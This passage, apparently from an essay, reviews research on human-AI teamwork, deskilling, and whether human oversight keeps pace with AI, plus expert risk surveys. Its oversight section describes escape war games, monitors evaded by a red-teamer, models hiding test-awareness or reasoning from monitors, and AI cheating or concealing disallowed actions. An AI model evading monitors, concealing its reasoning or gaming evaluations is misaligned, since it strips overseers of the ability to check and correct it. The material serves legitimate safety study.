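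Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions that were hardest for the AI. The participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because they accepted correct suggestions rather than caught wrong ones. They were not experts, who would probably have caught more wrong suggestions.

People and AI working together sometimes do better than either alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, GPT-4o alone answered 71%, and people working with GPT-4o did better than both. They improved even on questions GPT-4o couldn't answer alone. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) reports that people also improved on the results of smaller models that look up answers in documents. These models are all weak by the standards of late 2026, so the results fit the older pattern in which people help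 most when the machine isn't very good.

*Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) weakens the earlier hint that people help with creative work. In the experiment, one partner described a page layout in words and an AI tried to reproduce it. Pairs with a human ended up further from the target than pairs of AI systems, mainly because they got the proportions of individual elements wrong. This may reflect skill at describing shapes in words more than creativity, but much work with AI consists of describing things in words.

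### What happened in chess

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working as teams. In freestyle chess, players may use any computer help, and enthusiasts call such a team a centaur. The largest tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008, according to *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers beat grandmasters who had much more powerful machines.

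ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* notes that the best chess programs were already too strong for any human by then. So for some years people who could no longer beat a machine could still improve its play. This is an important exception to the pattern in the meta-analyses, because it shows that a weaker partner can help if she knows where the stronger one goes wrong.

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move and may use computers. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes a position in which a well-known book and the programs of the time recommended castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a winning endgame that was too far ahead for the programs to calculate.

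Programs based on neural networks then removed most of these opportunities within about two years. Edwards took the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. An earlier champion, Hans Berliner, had finished with 12 more wins than losses. According to a summary on Slashdot, 119 of the 136 games in Edwards's championship were draws. Edwards writes that strong tournaments now regularly end with every game drawn.

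Draws alone don't prove that people add nothing, because perfect chess may well end in a draw whoever chooses the moves. A better test would be a long match between Edwards and a beginner, with both using the same computers and the beginner always playing the computers' first choice. Edwards still sees some hope that people can contribute to slow manoeuvring when the pawns are locked together.

In correspondence chess, people stayed useful for about 15 years after machines had overtaken them. They might stay useful for longer in scientific research, because someone has to decide which problems are worth solving, while the aim of a chess game never changes. But AI is now improving much faster than chess programs were in 2005, so the period could also be much shorter.

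### Programmers who thought they were faster

Even people who work with AI every day may not know whether it helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they already worked on, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

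Outside experts were even further off, predicting time savings of almost 40%. But this was a hard setting for AI. The programmers had worked for an average of five years on their projects, which had strict standards and averaged over a million lines of code. Fewer than half of the programmers had used the main AI tool before. With so few people, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues stress that the result doesn't mean AI is useless to other programmers or that later models wouldn't help these ones.

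METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In its February report, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, though both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks AI was speeding programmers up by then, but considers the trial very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

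Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Leaving out those tasks can hide the time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would cut the time for three of them by 60% and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her 18% of her time overall, but if she keeps those three out of the trial, METR will measure no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

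*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, finds an overall speed-up of about 6%, which rises to 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour AI. People's own estimates are far higher. Respondents to METR's May survey (2026) thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. They thought it had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. Value isn't the same as speed, and the survey and the trial involved different people. Still, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers' estimates in the first trial had been.

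### Losing and gaining skill

The most direct evidence that working with AI can weaken a skilled person's abilities comes from colonoscopies. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

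*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that nobody assigned patients or periods at random, so the season or a change in the kinds of patients could explain some of the fall. AI can also more than make up for a loss of this size while it is running. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they did not. A loss of unaided skill becomes dangerous when the AI breaks down or when someone has to check it.

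A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
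|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but after it was removed they did no better than at the start, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. The experienced doctors neither gained from the AI nor lost skill afterwards. These two results may be connected, since people have little reason to rely on a tool that barely helps them.

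The Polish doctors did worse without AI while they were still using it for some patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. This is plausible and fairly reassuring, but a society that relies on AI would still be using it, like the Polish doctors.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is the best-designed study of skill loss. It reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Some practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version designed to protect learning, and some with no AI. The ordinary chatbot helped students while they had it, but they used it as a "crutch". When the researchers took it away, those students' grades were 17% lower than those of students who had practised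 without AI.

The version with safeguards largely avoided this harm, so the harm depended on how students used AI. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* explains the worry that people who skip the effort of solving problems won't learn enough to notice when a machine is wrong. The trial covered one subject at one school for one term, with a model that is now very old. It can't show whether the students caught up later.

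Working with AI can also build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI detection later did better without it than those who had trained conventionally. With only six people, one talented trainee might account for the difference, but a beginner could plausibly learn what to look for from a system that points it out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis and suggests that human–AI pairs do better when people get the AI's explanations and find out whether their decisions were right. If so, explanations and feedback could keep people skilled and help them contribute more when they work with AI.

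### From a few months to a lifetime

Short trials are good at detecting quick effects and at comparing ways of using AI, such as having it give hints instead of answers. They are much worse at predicting the effects of decades of use. The Polish doctors had learned their skill before AI arrived, so they could lose some of it and perhaps get it back, but someone who has used AI since childhood may never have learned the skill.

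A longer trial would have a different problem, because AI would change before the trial ended. The Norwegian study began before ChatGPT existed and used the same version of its software for more than three and a half years. If a trial followed doctors through their whole careers, its results would be about the effects of AI that had been out of use for 30 years.

Researchers are also finding it harder to recruit a comparison group that will work without AI. METR could not get enough programmers to give up AI for half their tasks, even when it paid them to do work they had chosen themselves. One programmer compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. This reluctance doesn't show that the programmers had become worse at working without AI, which METR didn't test. But researchers can't measure any such loss unless some people agree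 to work without it.

Trials of individuals can't show what would happen to a whole society either. A doctor who loses AI in a trial still has her colleagues, her textbooks and the senior doctors who trained her. If the same AI failed everywhere, every hospital would need experts at the same time. An average loss of skill might not matter much if a few thousand people kept theirs, but even a small one could be disastrous if concentrated among the people who repair power grids. This gap in the evidence matters because people could permanently lose control by becoming dependent on machines.

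Medical schools could get better evidence by randomly choosing some doctors to train without AI for their first few years and comparing them with the rest a decade later. They would have to start while there are still teachers who learned without AI.

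## Whether human oversight keeps pace

Overseers can fall behind machines because there is too much to check or because they no longer understand what they are checking. Hiring more people helps with the workload but does little good if none of them can follow the program they are reviewing.

### Too much to check

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them reviewing code. The amount of code then rises eightfold, as code merged per engineer did at Anthropic, while each line still takes as long to review. Reviewing it all would take 80 hours a week, twice her working hours. She could review half of the code if she did no other work. In her usual 10 hours, she could review an eighth of it properly or skim all of it at eight times her old speed.

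An enhanced engineer who reviewed code twice as fast would need 40 hours. She could keep up if she did nothing else, but only until output rose again. The company could instead hire two full-time reviewers for every engineer who directs the machines. That would be expensive but possible, so the shortage of human review is partly a choice about money.

The calculation also slightly overstates the problem, because a small tool that one person uses once doesn't need the same scrutiny as the code that trains a new model. But the rapid increase in code extends beyond one company. Anthropic reports that GitHub, where programmers around the world store and share software, received about a billion code changes in 2025 and was on course for about 14 billion in 2026.

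Companies use AI to check the work of AI. An automated reviewer based on Claude reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is impressive, because human engineers had missed them all. But if such bugs increase in proportion to the code, eight times as much code would still lead to more than five times as many incidents, even with a third of the bugs caught.

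Automated checks also create work for human reviewers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude rates each of its own conversations for misuse right after responding. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, including 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, the system would flag about 780 harmful conversations and nearly 10,000 harmless ones in every million, so more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. Claude also gives each conversation a priority score, which lets reviewers start with the worst.

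Even correct warnings can come faster than people can act on them. Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security holes in important software in the first weeks of a project to look for them. According to Anthropic, the hard part is now fixing them fast enough.

Some checks involve more records than people can practically read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for tests in which Claude had gained access to real outside computer systems. The first search covered about 141,000 records but left out some that it should have included. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records automatically and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. At five minutes each, reviewing those 9.2 million would have taken one person about 380 years of full-time work. Anthropic noticed the omission while gathering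 records to share with METR, which suggests that preparing for outside inspection can itself reveal mistakes.

### Judging a stronger system

Researchers working on "scalable oversight" look for ways a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). In one method, debate, two strong AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes.

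Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chance of success falls as the gap in ability between it and the system it oversees widens. They had language models play four games, each pitting an overseer against an opponent. The overseer had to identify a secret killer among the players, pick the right side in a debate, find a hidden fault in a program, or stop a fictional AI from escaping in a war game.

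Engels and colleagues rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the opponent's rating at a game is *D* points above the overseer's, the overseer succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent succeeds half the time. Its success rate falls to 24% when it is 200 points behind, 9% at 400 points behind, and 1% at 800.

Here *D* is a gap in skill at one game, and general ability doesn't raise both sides' skill equally. As models became more capable, their skill at spotting the killer improved faster than their skill at hiding. In debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage over the judge. Faulty code was the worrying case, because the models that planted faults gained more from extra ability than the inspectors did. They gained more mainly because more of their altered programs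 worked, not because the faults were harder to see.

People could also arrange overseers in a chain, so that a trusted weak AI checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Shorter steps make each check easier, but every check in the chain has to succeed. Suppose the final AI is 500 points more capable than the first overseer, and the game favours overseers by 200 points when both sides are equally capable. A single check across the whole gap succeeds 15% of the time. With two equal steps, each check succeeds 43% of the time and both succeed 18% of the time. With three, each succeeds 55% of the time, but all three succeed only 16% of the time.

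For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates, using whatever number of steps worked best:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Secret killer | 13.5% |
| Hidden fault in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

Debate looks much more effective than it is, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Oversight success rates fall further as the capability gap between the overseer and the system widens. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American standard that limits the chance of core damage in a nuclear reactor to less than one in 10,000 a year.

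These percentages aren't forecasts, because the models were playing assigned roles in simple games, and Engels and colleagues tested only single checks, then calculated how chains of them would perform. The differences between the games are more useful, since they suggest that developers should favour kinds of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system being overseen.

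Engels and colleagues also worked out how long control would last if oversight had to succeed repeatedly. If each new generation of AI had a 10% chance of permanently escaping human control, the chance that people were still in control would drop below one-half after seven generations. That would take seven years if each generation lasted a year, or seven months if each lasted a month. Faster self-improvement could therefore shorten the period of human control even if no individual check became less reliable.

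In this framework, enhancement would raise the overseer's rating. An overseer who is 400 points behind succeeds 9% of the time, and a gain of 100 points would raise that to 15%. That improvement is well worth having, but it would disappear once the machines also gained 100 points.

### Letting AI do the research

Oversight has a better chance of keeping pace if machines also speed up research on oversight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an April attempt to have them do this. In the experiment, a weak model taught a stronger one by giving it example answers, some of them wrong. The student scores 0 if it does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers. For example, if the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student could reach 80%, a score of 0.23 means the student gets about 65% right, and a score of 0.97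 means it gets just over 79%.

Two human researchers spent a week refining existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and recovered 97%. Anthropic gave each copy a vague starting point and a way to share findings with the others, but the copies chose and ran their own experiments. They worked 800 hours in total, far more than two people can work in a week, and cost about $18,000.

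The agents' success carried over only partly. Their best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, with the coding score still twice the human result, but their second-best method made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its real products, the method produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea at that scale and used a simple scoring method, so the failure doesn't prove that such methods can't work on large models. However, the company thinks its agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

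The 97% is consistent with the low success rates in the games, because the strong model in this experiment was not trying to mislead anyone. The researchers could also tell which methods worked because they had the correct answers, which people supervising a machine that has surpassed them won't have.

A follow-up in August was more encouraging and suggested that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap between the early model's scores on safety tests and perfect scores. The released version, which had the company's full training, closed 72%.

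But both percentages come from tests for known failures. Anthropic points out that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test, and it didn't check whether the improvements would survive further training.

Anthropic expects that if machines can supply plenty of ideas for alignment research, the main difficulty will be evaluating them. It warns of an "alien science" whose results people can't verify because they can't follow the reasoning. Automation could then produce safety methods faster while people understand less and less of why the methods work. One Anthropic employee described a similar loss of understanding, saying "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore" about days when everything breaks.

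### Who checks the checker?

A machine that checks another machine needs checking too, and so does any third machine brought in to check it. Anthropic already relies on Claude to review code that Claude wrote and to rate its own conversations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's models, also has a section in which Claude reviews the assessment. AI systems have sometimes tried to cheat in experiments or cover up disallowed actions, so people can't assume that either the machine being inspected or the one inspecting it will co-operate.

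Adding monitors helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two monitors misses one harmful change in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one harmful change in a hundred gets past both. If they are copies of the same model and miss the same changes, one in ten still gets through. This is a good reason to use models from different companies, and Wu and colleagues found that such models could catch some of each other's errors in medicine. But these models still learn from much of the same text, so they may miss some of the same changes.

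Examining a model's internal activity may help humans oversee it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns this activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, into ordinary text. One part writes a description, and another tries to reconstruct the numbers from it. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally classified its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output.

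Both parts of this tool start as copies of the model they are meant to explain. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful or understandable descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore sensibly confirmed their findings with independent methods, but people using the tool are again relying on one machine to explain another.

When AI systems check other AI systems, the chain of checks has to end with something people can trust without relying on another machine. For formal proofs, this is a core program small enough for people to inspect, which can check proofs too long for anyone to follow. Nobody has a comparably simple test of whether an AI system is safe, so for now a person has to make the final check.

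Enhanced overseers would probably be most useful as the last checkers, provided that their extra ability doesn't come from the same family of AI as the systems they check. The last checker has to make a few difficult judgements, and making them well matters more than making them quickly.

### What METR and Anthropic found

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of their training or the company's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher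 risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

The verdict is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but not about their successors, because it relies on limited ability, which self-improvement removes. METR used the same reasoning in a 2025 review of a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, where it concluded that a significant risk of sabotage was unlikely partly because that model's abilities were limited. Overseers who rely on this reasoning will need a different argument by the time machines are capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

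Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" between its first and second reports, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its screening for chemical and biological misuse that it had failed to notice earlier. METR (2026) reports that a human researcher standing in for a misbehaving AI got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, though METR thinks current models would find this very hard.

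In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, which Smith describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A complete explanation has proved very difficult, but translating internal activity into text works well enough that Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on it. These tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

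Overseers have caught many problems by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but this older method is getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People may therefore understand less about what the newest models are doing until the internal monitors improve.

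The reviews also arrive late. METR published its review of July's models on 20 October, almost a month after it published a summary of its tests on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

### Thresholds and approval points

Under a threshold policy, a company promises to add safeguards once its AI reaches a certain ability or rate of progress. The policy narrows the oversight gap only if people notice when the AI crosses the threshold and the safeguards they must then add are effective.

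Noticing acceleration is already difficult, as shown by METR and Anthropic's disagreement over the company's threshold for it. By the February 2026 round, models had reached the top scores on most of the tests, so Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

There is also disagreement about what should happen once AI crosses a risk threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the company's current policy no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if crossing a threshold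 doesn't oblige anyone to slow the machines' progress or speed up the checking, it won't narrow the gap between the two.

A threshold could instead depend on how people have set up the machines. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks which arrangements for self-improvement call for stronger safeguards. One sensible answer would be any arrangement that lets a system rewrite the tests used to evaluate it. Inspectors could check for this without measuring how fast research is going.

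Requiring human approval at fixed points narrows the gap, because the machines have to wait. A person might have to approve each new model before training starts, before the company uses it internally and before customers get it. Approval before internal use is especially important for self-improving machines, since a model can help build its successor without ever going on sale. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin complains that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding rules on internal use.

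METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release show how little a check can cover. METR (2026) had access for ten working days and used five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. It did not try to assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. A ten-day check is a minor delay for a company that finishes a model every six months, but if the company finished one every month, the check would take up nearly half of the working days between models and the pressure to shorten it would be much greater.

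Enhanced overseers could do more good at approval points than in everyday code review. At approval points, they would make only a few decisions and could spend weeks on each, so better understanding would matter more than speed. They would still need full access to the evidence and the authority to refuse approval.

### A pause that others can verify

A pause in AI development would let people catch up. Suppose machines change twice as fast as people can check the changes. After a year, people have a year's worth of checking left, which they could finish during a one-year pause. The backlog would grow again afterwards unless they had also found faster ways to check. A pause on new models also wouldn't stop existing ones from writing code, so it wouldn't reduce the workload of the engineer with 80 hours of review a week.

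Anthropic said in its June essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. They would also need proof that nobody was carrying on in secret, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Governments have built ways to verify arms treaties, but Anthropic says this took decades. A single company could pause immediately, but that would mainly put a different company in front.

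Inspectors inside the laboratories could solve part of this problem. In September, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working on site. Anthropic began in October by giving six people from METR nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, with no veto over what they publish about risk (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). These terms are much better than those Jurkovic and colleagues had.

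Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The lack of authority is the most serious objection, because a company can dismiss inspectors it has invited, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Invited inspectors can still reveal a great deal about a company that cooperates, but they can't verify a pause at one that refuses to let them in.

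Enhancement would add little to a short pause. A year is long enough to train more reviewers, but not to raise genetically enhanced ones.

### Promises of lasting human control

In November 2026, several governments called for permanent human control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI that month. According to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China, in its account of the talks, said that AI should stay "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

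These statements set a goal but do not help anyone reach it. A minister who signs hundreds of machine-drafted decisions a day has only nominal control over them. The British plan is the most promising because independent checks and shared incident reports would help overseers learn faster. It would narrow the gap further if it also specified how much checking a new model needs and required companies to wait for the results.

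"Always" is the hardest part of the promise to keep because, under Lo and Zhao's model, fewer people would have the skills to manage without AI as it became more reliable. Governments could pay some people to maintain those skills, as they pay reserve soldiers. But if only a few enhanced specialists could follow what the machines were doing, they would be the humans in control, and everyone else would need a way to check them.

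## What researchers, forecasters and the public expect

Researchers can't measure the risk of human extinction by experiment, so they ask people how likely they think it is. The answers range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, and even the medians depend on who answers and how the question is worded.

### The chance of extinction or disempowerment

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the usual benchmark, an October 2023 survey answered by 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About half of them estimated the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 5%, but the mean was 16% because a minority gave very high numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that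 the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

Kauk asked 241 language models the same question, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. The middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including earlier surveys. Someone who asks a few chatbots could therefore wrongly conclude that experts agree.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests). In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate estimates for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. *Views on AI Existential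 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of an audience at Harvard before the event.

| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Language models, 2026 | The same | 10% |
| Harvard audience | Nearly the same | About 50% |
| AI experts in a 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in that tournament | The same | 0.38% |
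| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% |

Some of these numbers differ because they refer to different events. If machines kept people comfortable but powerless, that would count as a disaster in the researchers' survey but not in the 2026 panel's. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would count in the panel's but not in the researchers', provided the survivors recovered. The Harvard result mostly reflects who attended, since people who go to an event on AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most.

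Experts give much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21.5% from AI with dangerous capabilities and 18% from the concentration of power. A loss of $100 billion, less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, was enough to count as catastrophic. For misaligned AI, the estimate was about 17%, falling to 9% if companies and governments took affordable precautions, though the experts may have had quite different precautions in mind.

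### Who replies, and to what wording

Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 replied. Of those who answered the main extinction question, 47% put the risk at 10% or more. If people with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share among the researchers contacted would be about 31%.

A bias that large seems unlikely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey invitation didn't mention risk, that the organisers paid participants, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts runs the survey, so it has an interest in defending it, but this last comparison is quite convincing. The *FAQ* also notes that a larger 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 4%.

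The wording of the question is a bigger problem. Another randomly chosen group estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, compared with 5% for the first group. The second estimate should not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The medians exaggerate the difference, though, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share of people answering 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%, which was enough to raise the median to 10%.

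Grace and colleagues cite a much worse case, in which college graduates estimated the risk from AI in two different ways and gave answers that differed by a factor of nearly a million. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but little can be read into the difference between 5% and 10%.

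They are also experts in AI rather than forecasting. Superforecasters have a better forecasting record, and in the 2022 tournament they thought extinction was about eight times less likely than the AI experts did. But their record comes mostly from questions that were resolved within a year or two, and it's far from obvious that the same skill works for something that has never happened.

### How fast AI research will accelerate

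Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely a modern version of Good's intelligence explosion argument was to be broadly right. It holds that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was an "even chance", which meant 41–60%.

The same survey suggests that researchers don't expect the change to be sudden. They gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after it first outperformed them at every task, and a 60% chance after 30 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports broadly similar views from a 2012–13 survey, in which experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI.

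METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot study with ten superforecasters and eight experts, who had experience of AI research or of forecasting AI progress. Participants estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by "effective compute", which counts both extra computing power and better algorithms. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

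Any such period has to begin by the start of 2027. Doubling the old pace wouldn't be enough, though METR thinks Anthropic has roughly done that on a different measure. If 2027 brought two years' worth of progress at the old pace, 2028 would have to bring four.

The two groups nearly agreed about what would change their minds. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. There were only eighteen participants, so replacing one or two of them could have moved these medians a lot, and METR calls the results only suggestive. The experts also weren't typical of the field, since only one had a doctorate in computer science.

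Events have already overtaken two forecasts of AI progress and nearly caught up with a third:

- In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five problems out of 15, so it is a smaller leap than it sounds.
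- In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had even closed, so AI had almost reached the forecast with more than seven months to go.
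- In 2023, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. It was proving major new theorems by 2026.

This record is a good reason to suspect that the longer-term forecasts are also too late. The spring 2026 panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. AGI here meant AI that could outperform highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work for a reasonable price. The panel was predicting when most of its members would agree that AGI existed, which could be some time after it arrived.

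Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second would take 69 years longer.

### Which beliefs drive the numbers

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates from prominent individuals. Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99.9% and Yann LeCun at less than 0.01%.

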